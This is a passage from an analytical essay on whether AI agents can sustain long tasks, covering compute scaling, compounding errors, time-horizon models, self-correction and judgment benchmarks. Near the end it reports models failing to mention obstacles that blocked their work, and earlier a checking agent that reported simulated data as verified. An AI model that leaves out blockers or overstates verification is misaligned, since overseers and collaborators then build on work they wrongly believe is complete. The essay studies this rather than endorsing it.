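Two studies from 2026 report similar harm in smaller models. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made two open models reason for set lengths on 60 competition problems. The better model's score rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of less than one problem. They also counted 79 changes from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and 24 from wrong to right, which should have lowered the score by far more than 0.9 points. The study gives much better evidence of diminishing returns than of harm.

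Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted models after each step of reasoning and forced them to answer. Stopping at the first correct answer beat the models' usual stopping point by nearly 10 points on average. But only someone who already knows the answer can stop there, and checking after every step gives a model many chances to be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet models abandoned a correct answer less often on those (11%) than on free-form questions (24%). Most of their tests used open models that answer questions about images.

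Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on 2026 frontier models, so the evidence on newer models is indirect. The curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study can't show harm from extra compute, because a correct answer still earns credit after the model replaces it. When they scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents could run the code, models that found a correct answer kept it. The study included models released as late as March 2026, so the tendency to abandon correct answers had not disappeared.

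In that study, McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. The rest of a multimillion-token run went to further calls, tool use and rereading. A model can therefore gain from millions of tokens across a run and still do worse if it thinks too long before a single answer. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak.

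### What a curve adds to a score

Benchmark scores are often reported without the token budget used to get them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 gave no token budget and 28 didn't say how many submissions each run allowed.

Evaluators often raise the compute limit until a model's score levels off, then report that score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this result isn't well defined if the score never levels off. Evaluators can instead choose a target score and report how much compute a model needs to reach it. This shows differences in efficiency but gives no finite number for a model that never reaches the target.

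A curve can also show when to stop raising the token budget. AISI and Irregular divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On hard tasks, this cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because more runs had time to finish. It later rose, as they had expected, because more of the extra tokens went to runs that had already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem the model couldn't solve.

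To study sustained reasoning, evaluators need to plot performance against compute on the same tasks for both a single long run and the same budget split among fresh runs. They should score the model's final answer, because scoring the best answer it reached along the way hides cases where it later switched to a worse one. On this measure, a model shows sustained reasoning where the single run stays ahead as the budget grows.

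The amount of compute a model had per task in training may also matter. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) separates gains up to the largest amount used in training from gains beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation. He thinks extrapolation is recent and that AI companies are still learning to exploit it. If a model's gains stop near that training maximum, sustained work probably needs training on long runs, which would make it a separate requirement in the causal sense. If the gains continue well past the maximum, at least some of the ability carries over from shorter work.

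## Is a long task harder than the sum of its steps?

Ability on short work may carry over to long work through arithmetic alone. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. It then completes the whole task with probability p^n. This is the null model, in which a long task is only as hard as its steps put together. The longest task the model can complete with probability s has about

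ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

A model that gets 99.9% of single steps right can complete tasks ten times as long, at a 50% success rate, as a model that gets 99% right. On a 200-question test of single steps, the two models would differ by about two questions. A large gap on long tasks can therefore come from a difference in single-step accuracy that is too small for a short benchmark to detect. This is the strongest argument that endurance is not a separate requirement.

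Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found gaps of this kind. They gave models a dictionary pairing words with numbers and asked them to look up and add the numbers for a list of words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the null model, those lengths correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step.

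Real agents violate the null model's assumptions in two ways. A mistake can make the next one more likely, which shortens the tasks an agent can finish. Agents can also repair their mistakes, which lets them finish longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes half of its errors is effectively right on 99.5% of them, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 138.

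### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a human would need for it. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

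Given the 50% time horizon, the model predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5)), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. It put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, or 0.18 times as long. The half-life model predicts 0.32 times as long, or 44 minutes, so GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than the model implies. But these estimates are rough. A comment on *tdko's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives 95% intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon, and the predicted 44 minutes is well inside the second interval.

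One model's figures can't rule out a constant failure rate, but other models deviate from it in the same direction. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts they would be about three times shorter.

A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce this gap even if the failure rate never changed during any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on the easy half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths. At longer lengths, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so its successes come mostly from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

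METR's tasks vary in ways that length doesn't capture. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours but about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. Errors in the human times add to the gap between 50% and 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that they tend to push 80% horizons down and, for the most capable models, 50% horizons up.

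### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Another explanation for the gap is that agents become less likely to fail as they go. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1, rises if it is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. If κ is about two-thirds, the 80% horizon is 0.18 of the 50% horizon, which matches the ratio for GPT-5.

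For people, κ was about 0.37. Hamilton took this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI agents keep making errors throughout. Larger models had lower failure rates but not lower values of κ. If that interpretation were right, it would be good evidence for a separate ability, because scaling would improve accuracy without giving models whatever makes people steadier over time.

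Ord revised his view in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. He also warned that there isn't enough data to determine how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the available data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of that length is a twentieth of METR's.

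However, the curves cannot support either man's conclusion about what happens within a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the entire curve could come from a mix of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mix in which the failure rate rises during every task. The comparison with people has the same weakness, because a group with different skills also produces a curve that flattens out.

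GPT-5's published ratio of 0.18 meets Zhao's condition. But Zhao's own fit to an earlier release of METR's data gives GPT-5 a steeper curve and an implied ratio of about 0.29, which doesn't meet it. Results for individual models evidently depend a good deal on how the analyst fits the curve.

If some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length, two runs of the same task will usually both succeed or both fail. Zhao used this agreement between runs to separate differences between tasks from changes in the failure rate within a task, and found no evidence that the rate falls. For several leading models, the estimates suggested that it rises, but that result disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

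Even with repeated runs, Zhao has to assume that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be on their own in order to read the estimates as failure rates within a task. Data that record only whether an agent finished usually can't test this assumption, so researchers need to score the steps separately.

### The horizon residual

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that failures compound non-linearly as tasks get longer, and that skill at the parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task. The null model also predicts a non-linear decline, so a steep decline alone isn't evidence of anything beyond ordinary errors.

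Peng and colleagues designed the horizon residual to measure what is left over. Evaluators start the agent at each stage of a task with all the earlier ones correctly completed, then multiply its success rates on the stages to get the expected success rate on the whole task. The residual is

ln(expected success ÷ observed success)

For example, an agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The agent then succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its results on separate repairs.

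A positive residual means the agent does worse on the full task than the stage results predict, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent's earlier edits may have damaged the code, or it may have lost track of the goal in a long transcript. The comparison may also be unfair, because dividing a task into stages gives the agent a plan, and starting each stage separately may give it a larger total token budget.

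A residual near zero means compounding alone can account for the result. The agent's history may still have had an effect, because damage from earlier mistakes and gains from repairing them could cancel out. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from errors or learned from feedback, but its accuracy could still have fallen during the run.

The measure also needs a lot of data when success is rare. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives the 1.41 in the example a 95% margin of plus or minus about 0.9, so the true shortfall could be anything from less than a factor of two to nearly a factor of ten. Peng and colleagues found no published study that used the full procedure, so the evidence on whether long tasks are harder than the sum of their steps comes from partial comparisons.

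### Steps that get harder

The HORIZON benchmark lengthens tasks under controlled conditions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reports more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In some domains, the researchers inserted extra steps that the agent couldn't skip. In others, they combined separate tasks, which adds work but few dependencies between steps.

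A language model then assigned each failed run one or more of seven types of failure, such as misreading the instructions or forgetting a constraint. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. On a pilot set of 40 runs, agreement between the model's labels and a human's was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among human annotators was 0.61.

These labels describe failures but don't establish their causes. Longer tasks involve more planning and more to remember, so those failures could become more common even if each decision were as easy as before. One of the paper's examples is harder to explain by compounding errors. A robot agent can reliably move a single block but fails completely when a task needs three moves in sequence. If it succeeded at each move 90% of the time, it should complete all three 73% of the time. Either the individual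 moves are harder in the longer task, or combining them adds difficulty.

Sinha and colleagues tested one way earlier work can make later steps harder. In another version of their adding task, the model received one word per turn and reported the running total without reasoning first. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the conversation grew. Even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

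To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on that turn after an error-free history, so length alone wasn't a problem for them, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

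Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right, or because they worked through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Telling models to check their previous totals didn't reliably help.

Even when a model reasons, a longer task can make individual steps harder. In Zhao's experiments, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B carried out a chain of small calculations, each of which used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48, even though the first 24 steps and their numbers were identical.

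Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao kept the lists long but asked for only 24 results, accuracy hardly recovered. On another model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by about 32 points, and the longer lists accounted for roughly half of that drop. In both models, the second half of the task was also harder than the first. For Qwen3-8B at 48 steps, the share of runs that finished without an error was about 50 points lower than it would have been if both halves had been equally hard.

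Restarting partway through restored most of the lost accuracy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell back to about what it was on a short task. A real agent can do this only if something has verified the intermediate result.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that a long task can be harder than the sum of its steps. But the tasks are artificial, and an agent with a computer would write a short program to do them. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, and judged that between 20% and 48% of failed runs on three agent benchmarks resembled it. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs are wrong is subjective.

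### Building on one's own code

Software development is a more realistic test because an agent's mistakes stay in the code after the conversation ends. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested 12 models on sequences of development milestones. Scores were above 80% when each milestone started from the project's real code, but the best score was 38.03% when agents had to keep building on their own work.

That drop of more than 40 points is weaker evidence for an extra difficulty than it looks because, as Peng and colleagues point out, nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the whole sequence. If a milestone works only when it and three earlier ones are all correct, and each has an 80% chance of being correct, the null model predicts that the milestone will work only 41% of the time.

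Compounding alone seems unable to explain one agent's fall from 93.2% to 21.1% on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. If those scores were success rates, a drop that large would require a chain of about 22 milestones, but the benchmark averages only 14 per project (98 milestones across seven projects). However, this is a single result, and an agent chosen for its large drop may not be typical.

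*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, nearly all of them three bugs long, and tested seven models in three setups. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the earlier bugs in the chain already had the developers' correct fixes, but only 36.5% when the code contained the agent's own earlier fixes, right or wrong.

The later bugs were not harder in themselves. When starting from correct code, most models did better on the third bug than on the first. In the simplest setup, agents failed on later bugs 663 times, and 318 of those failures were on bugs that the same agent had fixed when starting from correct code. Some of the 318 are probably due to chance, since an agent may fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

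Most of the decline matches the null model, in which one missed bug ruins every later step. The last column below shows the result expected under that model, calculated by multiplying the success rates for steps that start from correct code.

| Model and bug | From correct code | From the agent's own code | If one miss ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, bug 1 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, bug 2 | 70.4% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
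| GPT-5.5, bug 3 | 75.9% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, bug 1 | 51.2% | 51.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, bug 2 | 58.1% | 33.7% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, bug 3 | 56.4% | 20.6% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than this prediction and GPT-5.4-mini slightly better. The prediction is rough because it multiplies averages over many chains, but success rates for whole chains allow a better calculation. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started from correct code each time, and in 17.0% when they built on their own code. This is close to the comparison Peng and colleagues want, and it gives a horizon residual of only ln(20.0 ÷ 17.0), or 0.16 nats. The chain success rate fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and setup, so the extra difficulty may be real, but it is small.

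Jin and colleagues consider whole-chain success less informative because a single missed bug fails the chain. They emphasize the loss per bug and conclude that agents need better long-horizon reasoning. Their results show that agents rarely recover from a bad fix. When working from their own code, agents solved the third bug in about 22% of chains, and in most of those they had fixed every bug. But the null model already assumes no recovery, so this is evidence that agents fail to repair damage, not that later steps become harder when the earlier ones went well.

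Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next barely helped. On average, agents fixed 36.9% of bugs with it and 36.5% without it. Clearing the conversation didn't solve the problem either, because the damage was in the code. When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to one shared file, the cause was usually something the agent had left out. In one project, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later fix failed because it needed the changes to the other three. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports, so part of this loss is unfair to the agents.

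The loss per bug was also similar for all seven models, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4-mini to 42% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when averaged over the three setups. Ranked by success, the models fall in almost the same order whether they start from correct code or from their own, with only two pairs of close neighbors changing places. If building on one's own work were a separate ability in the statistical sense, some models should have been much better at it than their single-bug results suggest. None was, although chains of three bugs are too short to show what would happen over days of work.

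## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes?

An agent that repairs half of its errors can finish tasks about twice as long as one that repairs none, yet the agents in Jin and colleagues' bug chains rarely recovered from a bad fix. To correct a mistake, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error, repair it and know when to stop. For example, an accountant who sees that two totals disagree still has to trace the difference to an invoice entered twice, delete the duplicate, and leave the books alone once the totals match.

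### Why a second look can lower the score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and then reviews every answer without outside help. It identifies 10 of its 20 mistakes and corrects 5 of them, but it also changes 8 right answers to wrong ones. Its score falls from 80 to 77, even though it corrected 25% of its wrong answers and changed only 10% of its right ones.

If a is the share of answers that are right, m the share of wrong answers the model mends and s the share of right answers it spoils, accuracy after one review is

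a(1 − s) + (1 − a)m

Review therefore helps only if m ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), a threshold that rises with the model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the model must mend wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and at 95%, more than 19 times.

If a verifier tells the model which 20 answers are wrong, the model still fixes half of them but leaves the correct answers alone, so its score rises to 90. The table shows both cases over more rounds, assuming the rates stay the same.

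| Rounds of review | Score without a verifier | Score with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 77 | 90 |
| 2 | 75 | 95 |
| 3 | 74 | 97.5 |

The score keeps falling toward 71 without a verifier. A verifier would make it rise, but in practice more slowly than this, because the remaining mistakes are usually the harder ones.

That selection effect probably explains why GPT-3.5 corrected a larger share of its errors than the strongest model did in a 2025 comparison of three models, a result that Chen and colleagues call counter-intuitive. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and corrected 26.8% of its errors unaided, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and corrected only 16.7%. The strongest model made just 6 errors per 100 questions, presumably on the ones it found hardest. In the same comparison, a model's success at detecting errors did not predict its success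 at correcting them, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

### Self-review before and after reasoning models

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models improved their answers by criticizing their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the experimenters knowing the right answers. The experimenters stopped the review as soon as an answer was correct, so the model never had a chance to change it to a wrong one.

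Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first. When the researchers ended the review as soon as an answer was correct, it reached 97.5%, correcting 4 of its 9 mistakes. When GPT-4 had to judge its answers itself, its score fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, so it must have changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options looked relevant and that the request to review pushed the model toward a different option.

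The wording of that request matters. With three prompts worded more neutrally, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the mathematics problems fell only 0.5 to 1.5 points after two rounds of review, a difference of one to three questions. Self-review did not help, but the experiment is weak evidence that it did much harm.

Huang and colleagues also compared self-correction with other uses of the same compute. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses per question, scored 83.0% on grade-school mathematics. A simple vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. For a text-generation task, they found that earlier researchers had put useful instructions in the review prompt but not in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved the instructions to the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

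Reinforcement learning made reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 more likely to check their steps and back out of bad approaches. Their developers rewarded the models for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and both habits raise the chance of a correct answer.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted an error in each model's reasoning and let the model continue. Every model corrected itself some of the time, but only R1 avoided a meaningful drop in accuracy. Reasoning training may not fully explain these recoveries, because Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are not reasoning models, recovered about as well on one mathematics benchmark as the smaller reasoning model QwQ 32B. A planted error may also be easier to spot than a real one, since it can be a mistake the model would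 never have made.

### Mistakes that a model makes every time

A model's own mistakes can be much harder to correct, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD*. They tested models on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which the model has to swap two blocks of colored checkers along a one-dimensional board by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers on each side, this takes 195 moves. They gave the models the winning strategy and allowed no tools, so the only difficulty was carrying it out.

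Making each move in a separate model call generally worked better than producing the whole solution at once, because earlier reasoning could no longer interfere with later moves. But a model given only the current board can't detect that an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

A model can avoid most of its mistakes by voting on every move if those mistakes are rare and random. This works for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, where OpenAI's o4-mini erred at most 8% of the time on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, the models made almost no mistakes on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few. o4-mini tended to leave out a checker when copying a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker to a long row of blue ones. More votes don't help on such moves, because most of the votes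 contain the same mistake.

Their remedy, LEAD, starts with a vote on the next move. If the votes disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current position and again from the position before it. Each plan implies a choice for the disputed move, and the harness takes a vote among those choices. With 12 checkers on each side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 16% of runs with ordinary voting and 56% with LEAD. With 13 on each side, LEAD succeeded in 76% of runs, while the methods that treat each move in isolation no longer worked.

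LEAD works because a model can fail at a move from one starting point and manage it from another. On the hardest move of a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that move and always right when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that looking ahead also lets a model notice contradictions and revise its plan, but in their tests lookahead mattered less than the vote across starting points. With 13 checkers, o4-mini's success fell from 76% to 28% without lookahead and to zero without the vote.

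In LEAD, the harness detects many of the errors by looking for disagreement among the model's answers. This fails when a model is consistently wrong. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2 so often gave the same wrong answer 17 times in a row that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70. LEAD also used about 7 million tokens per solution for o4-mini with 13 checkers, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, it used 21 times as many.

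Any of these models could probably write a short program that solves the puzzle, so the result matters mainly for work that a short program can't do. It shows that extra compute can correct systematic errors if it gives the model a different view of the problem. A different model might correct them with less compute, because the hard moves differed largely from model to model.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

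In ordinary agent work, the information needed to notice a mistake is often already in the record. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the agents gave their final output, but they acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

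Noticing a problem didn't lead to a repair either. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent ended up in the same loop. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it after going back.

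These figures are weak evidence of how often agents repair their mistakes in general, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failures. A run in which an agent fully repaired its one serious error would probably have succeeded and so been excluded. They did find some runs in which agents repaired a genuine error and then failed because of a different one. Someone who already knows that a run failed can also see contradicting evidence more easily.

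The evidence has other limitations. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so they don't represent the models of late 2026. Claude did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators on the same protocol. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. Some agents also had no chance to correct themselves. In 55% of the runs by one system, Magentic-One, the harness wrote the final answer, typically after a content filter had crashed the agent in charge.

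Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Nobody has rerun the tasks with such a reviewer, so we don't know how many failures it would have prevented.

### Work without a verifier

A reliable check can greatly improve a model's planning. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a benchmark of travel plans that must satisfy many constraints, such as a budget and dates. GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models managed about 10%. The best system that combined reasoning models with formal verifiers and critics reached about 65%. The systems differed in other ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the verifiers, but feedback that identifies a broken constraint gives the model a specific error to fix.

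They also describe a 2026 study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results. Its researchers partly attributed this to a "verification gap", in which an agent often couldn't tell which of its attempts had solved the task. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues found that models kept their correct solutions when they could run their code, but often abandoned correct answers to clinical questions.

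Much of the work that takes people weeks has no equivalent of a test suite or a proof checker. A researcher, for example, has to choose a project long before anyone can know whether it will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would match it on 77%.

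Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Among judgments that researchers were strongly confident in, estimated agreement rose from 53% before the discussion to 68% afterward. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The 77% therefore applies to choices on which experts tend to agree, and it would be lower for research proposals in general.

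The model scores are too imprecise to rank the models. Random guessing on 92 pairs would match Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested several models, so even the best result could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the best on general agent benchmarks. However, Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. They think future models could match human researchers.

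TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. A reader of the LessWrong post on TASTE doubted that either the experts or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. If so, the results don't show how much more deliberation would help the models.

Some models' judgments depend on details that shouldn't matter. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests 14 models on 502 questions about choices that come up in long research and engineering tasks. Swapping the order of the two options changed many models' answers, so the paper tests every question in both orders and gives credit only if the model is right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%. A model that reviews its own work without such a precaution might prefer its revised plan only because it read that plan last.

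### Stopping and reporting

An agent also has to decide when its work is finished. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks the model ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. These are anecdotes, but they describe opposite errors in judging when to stop. A larger token budget would help with neither, because an agent that stops early leaves the extra tokens unused and an agent in a loop wastes them.

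When a model can't solve a problem, it can still tell the user, who may be able to solve it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

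The models may have missed the obstacle, or noticed it and left it out of their report. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models could often recognize the obstacle but didn't report it. But an instruction to report obstacles might also make a model look for them more carefully. Either way, when an obstacle goes unreported in a long project, people and other agents may build on work that they wrongly believe is complete.

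### Can more compute supply the judgment?

Extra compute helps a model correct itself when it can use the extra tokens to check its work. LEAD did this by having a model compare its own predictions from different starting points.

More compute helps a model much less if it can't tell good work from bad. It can generate a hundred research plans and still choose a poor one, and further rounds of review may replace a good plan with a worse one. The improvement since 2023 also suggests that self-correction depends on training, because models got better at revision after developers rewarded them for correct answers. A larger run-time budget lets a model keep revising for longer, but extra rounds of review did not produce the ability to revise well in Huang and colleagues' tests.

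Self-evaluation is therefore the best candidate so far for a part of sustained reasoning that extra compute alone doesn't supply. The case for calling it a separate requirement is strongest in the causal sense, because better judgment seems to need its own training or an outside check. There is still little direct evidence about work without a verifier. It would be useful to run TASTE at several token budgets, with and without discussion among copies of the model, and check whether agreement with the experts rises.

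Even if judgment is a separate requirement, it isn't specific to long work. Choosing between two proposals is a short task, and TASTE scores it much as any other benchmark would. Poor judgment does more harm in a long project, because a bad early decision can spoil everything that follows, but a short test could reveal the weakness.

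## What keeps a long run from being cut off?

An agent with good judgment can fail a long task because its run ends before the work is done. The run may end because of a limit of the model, a cap the operator set, a software fault or a person's decision to stop it. Only some of these are evidence about the agent's ability, so a test of sustained reasoning has to record why each run ended.

### How runs end

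The best-known limit is the context window. Once a run's history no longer fits, the harness has to drop some of it or stop. Providers also cap how many tokens a model may write in one call, so a long file can break off in the middle. The whole run ends when it has used up its token budget.

Time limits end runs too. A harness may time out a slow command, and an operator may limit the hours for the whole task. The benchmark RE-Bench, for example, sets limits of up to eight hours.

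A crash can wipe out everything the agent has not saved, such as its plan and half-finished edits. The crash may have nothing to do with the task, as when a content filter shut down the agent in charge of Magentic-One. Wang and colleagues found that human annotators had blamed a different agent in 21 of 25 such runs.

An agent stuck in a loop uses up whichever limit comes first. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, when a dialog box stopped responding. The agent recognized the problem but kept going back to the same box for more than 400 steps. Each step also costs money, and an operator may end a run because the likely result is no longer worth the price.

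A person may also stop a run that is going well. Suppose a company requires an engineer to approve every change to its payment system, and an agent waits all night for approval. The delay results from the company's choice about oversight and doesn't show that the agent was unable to continue. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping can preserve safety but block completion. Removing the approval step would allow longer runs from the same model, but at greater risk.

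### Why the history has to shrink

A large enough context window would let a model keep its whole history, but rereading that history is expensive. If every step adds k tokens and the model rereads everything each time, the first step processes k tokens, the second 2k and the third 3k. Over n steps, the total is

k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

At 2,000 tokens per step, a 500-step run builds up a history of 1 million tokens but processes 250.5 million in total. A run twice as long processes about four times as many.

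Caching reduces the computation needed to reread text. When a model reads a token, it computes intermediate values that it uses again when processing later tokens. The server can store these values and reuse them as long as the text before them stays the same. In August 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that agent workloads with contexts of a million tokens could reuse more than 95% of their input this way. But the stored values for long conversations fill the chips' fastest memory, so servers have to move some of them to slower memory or disks.

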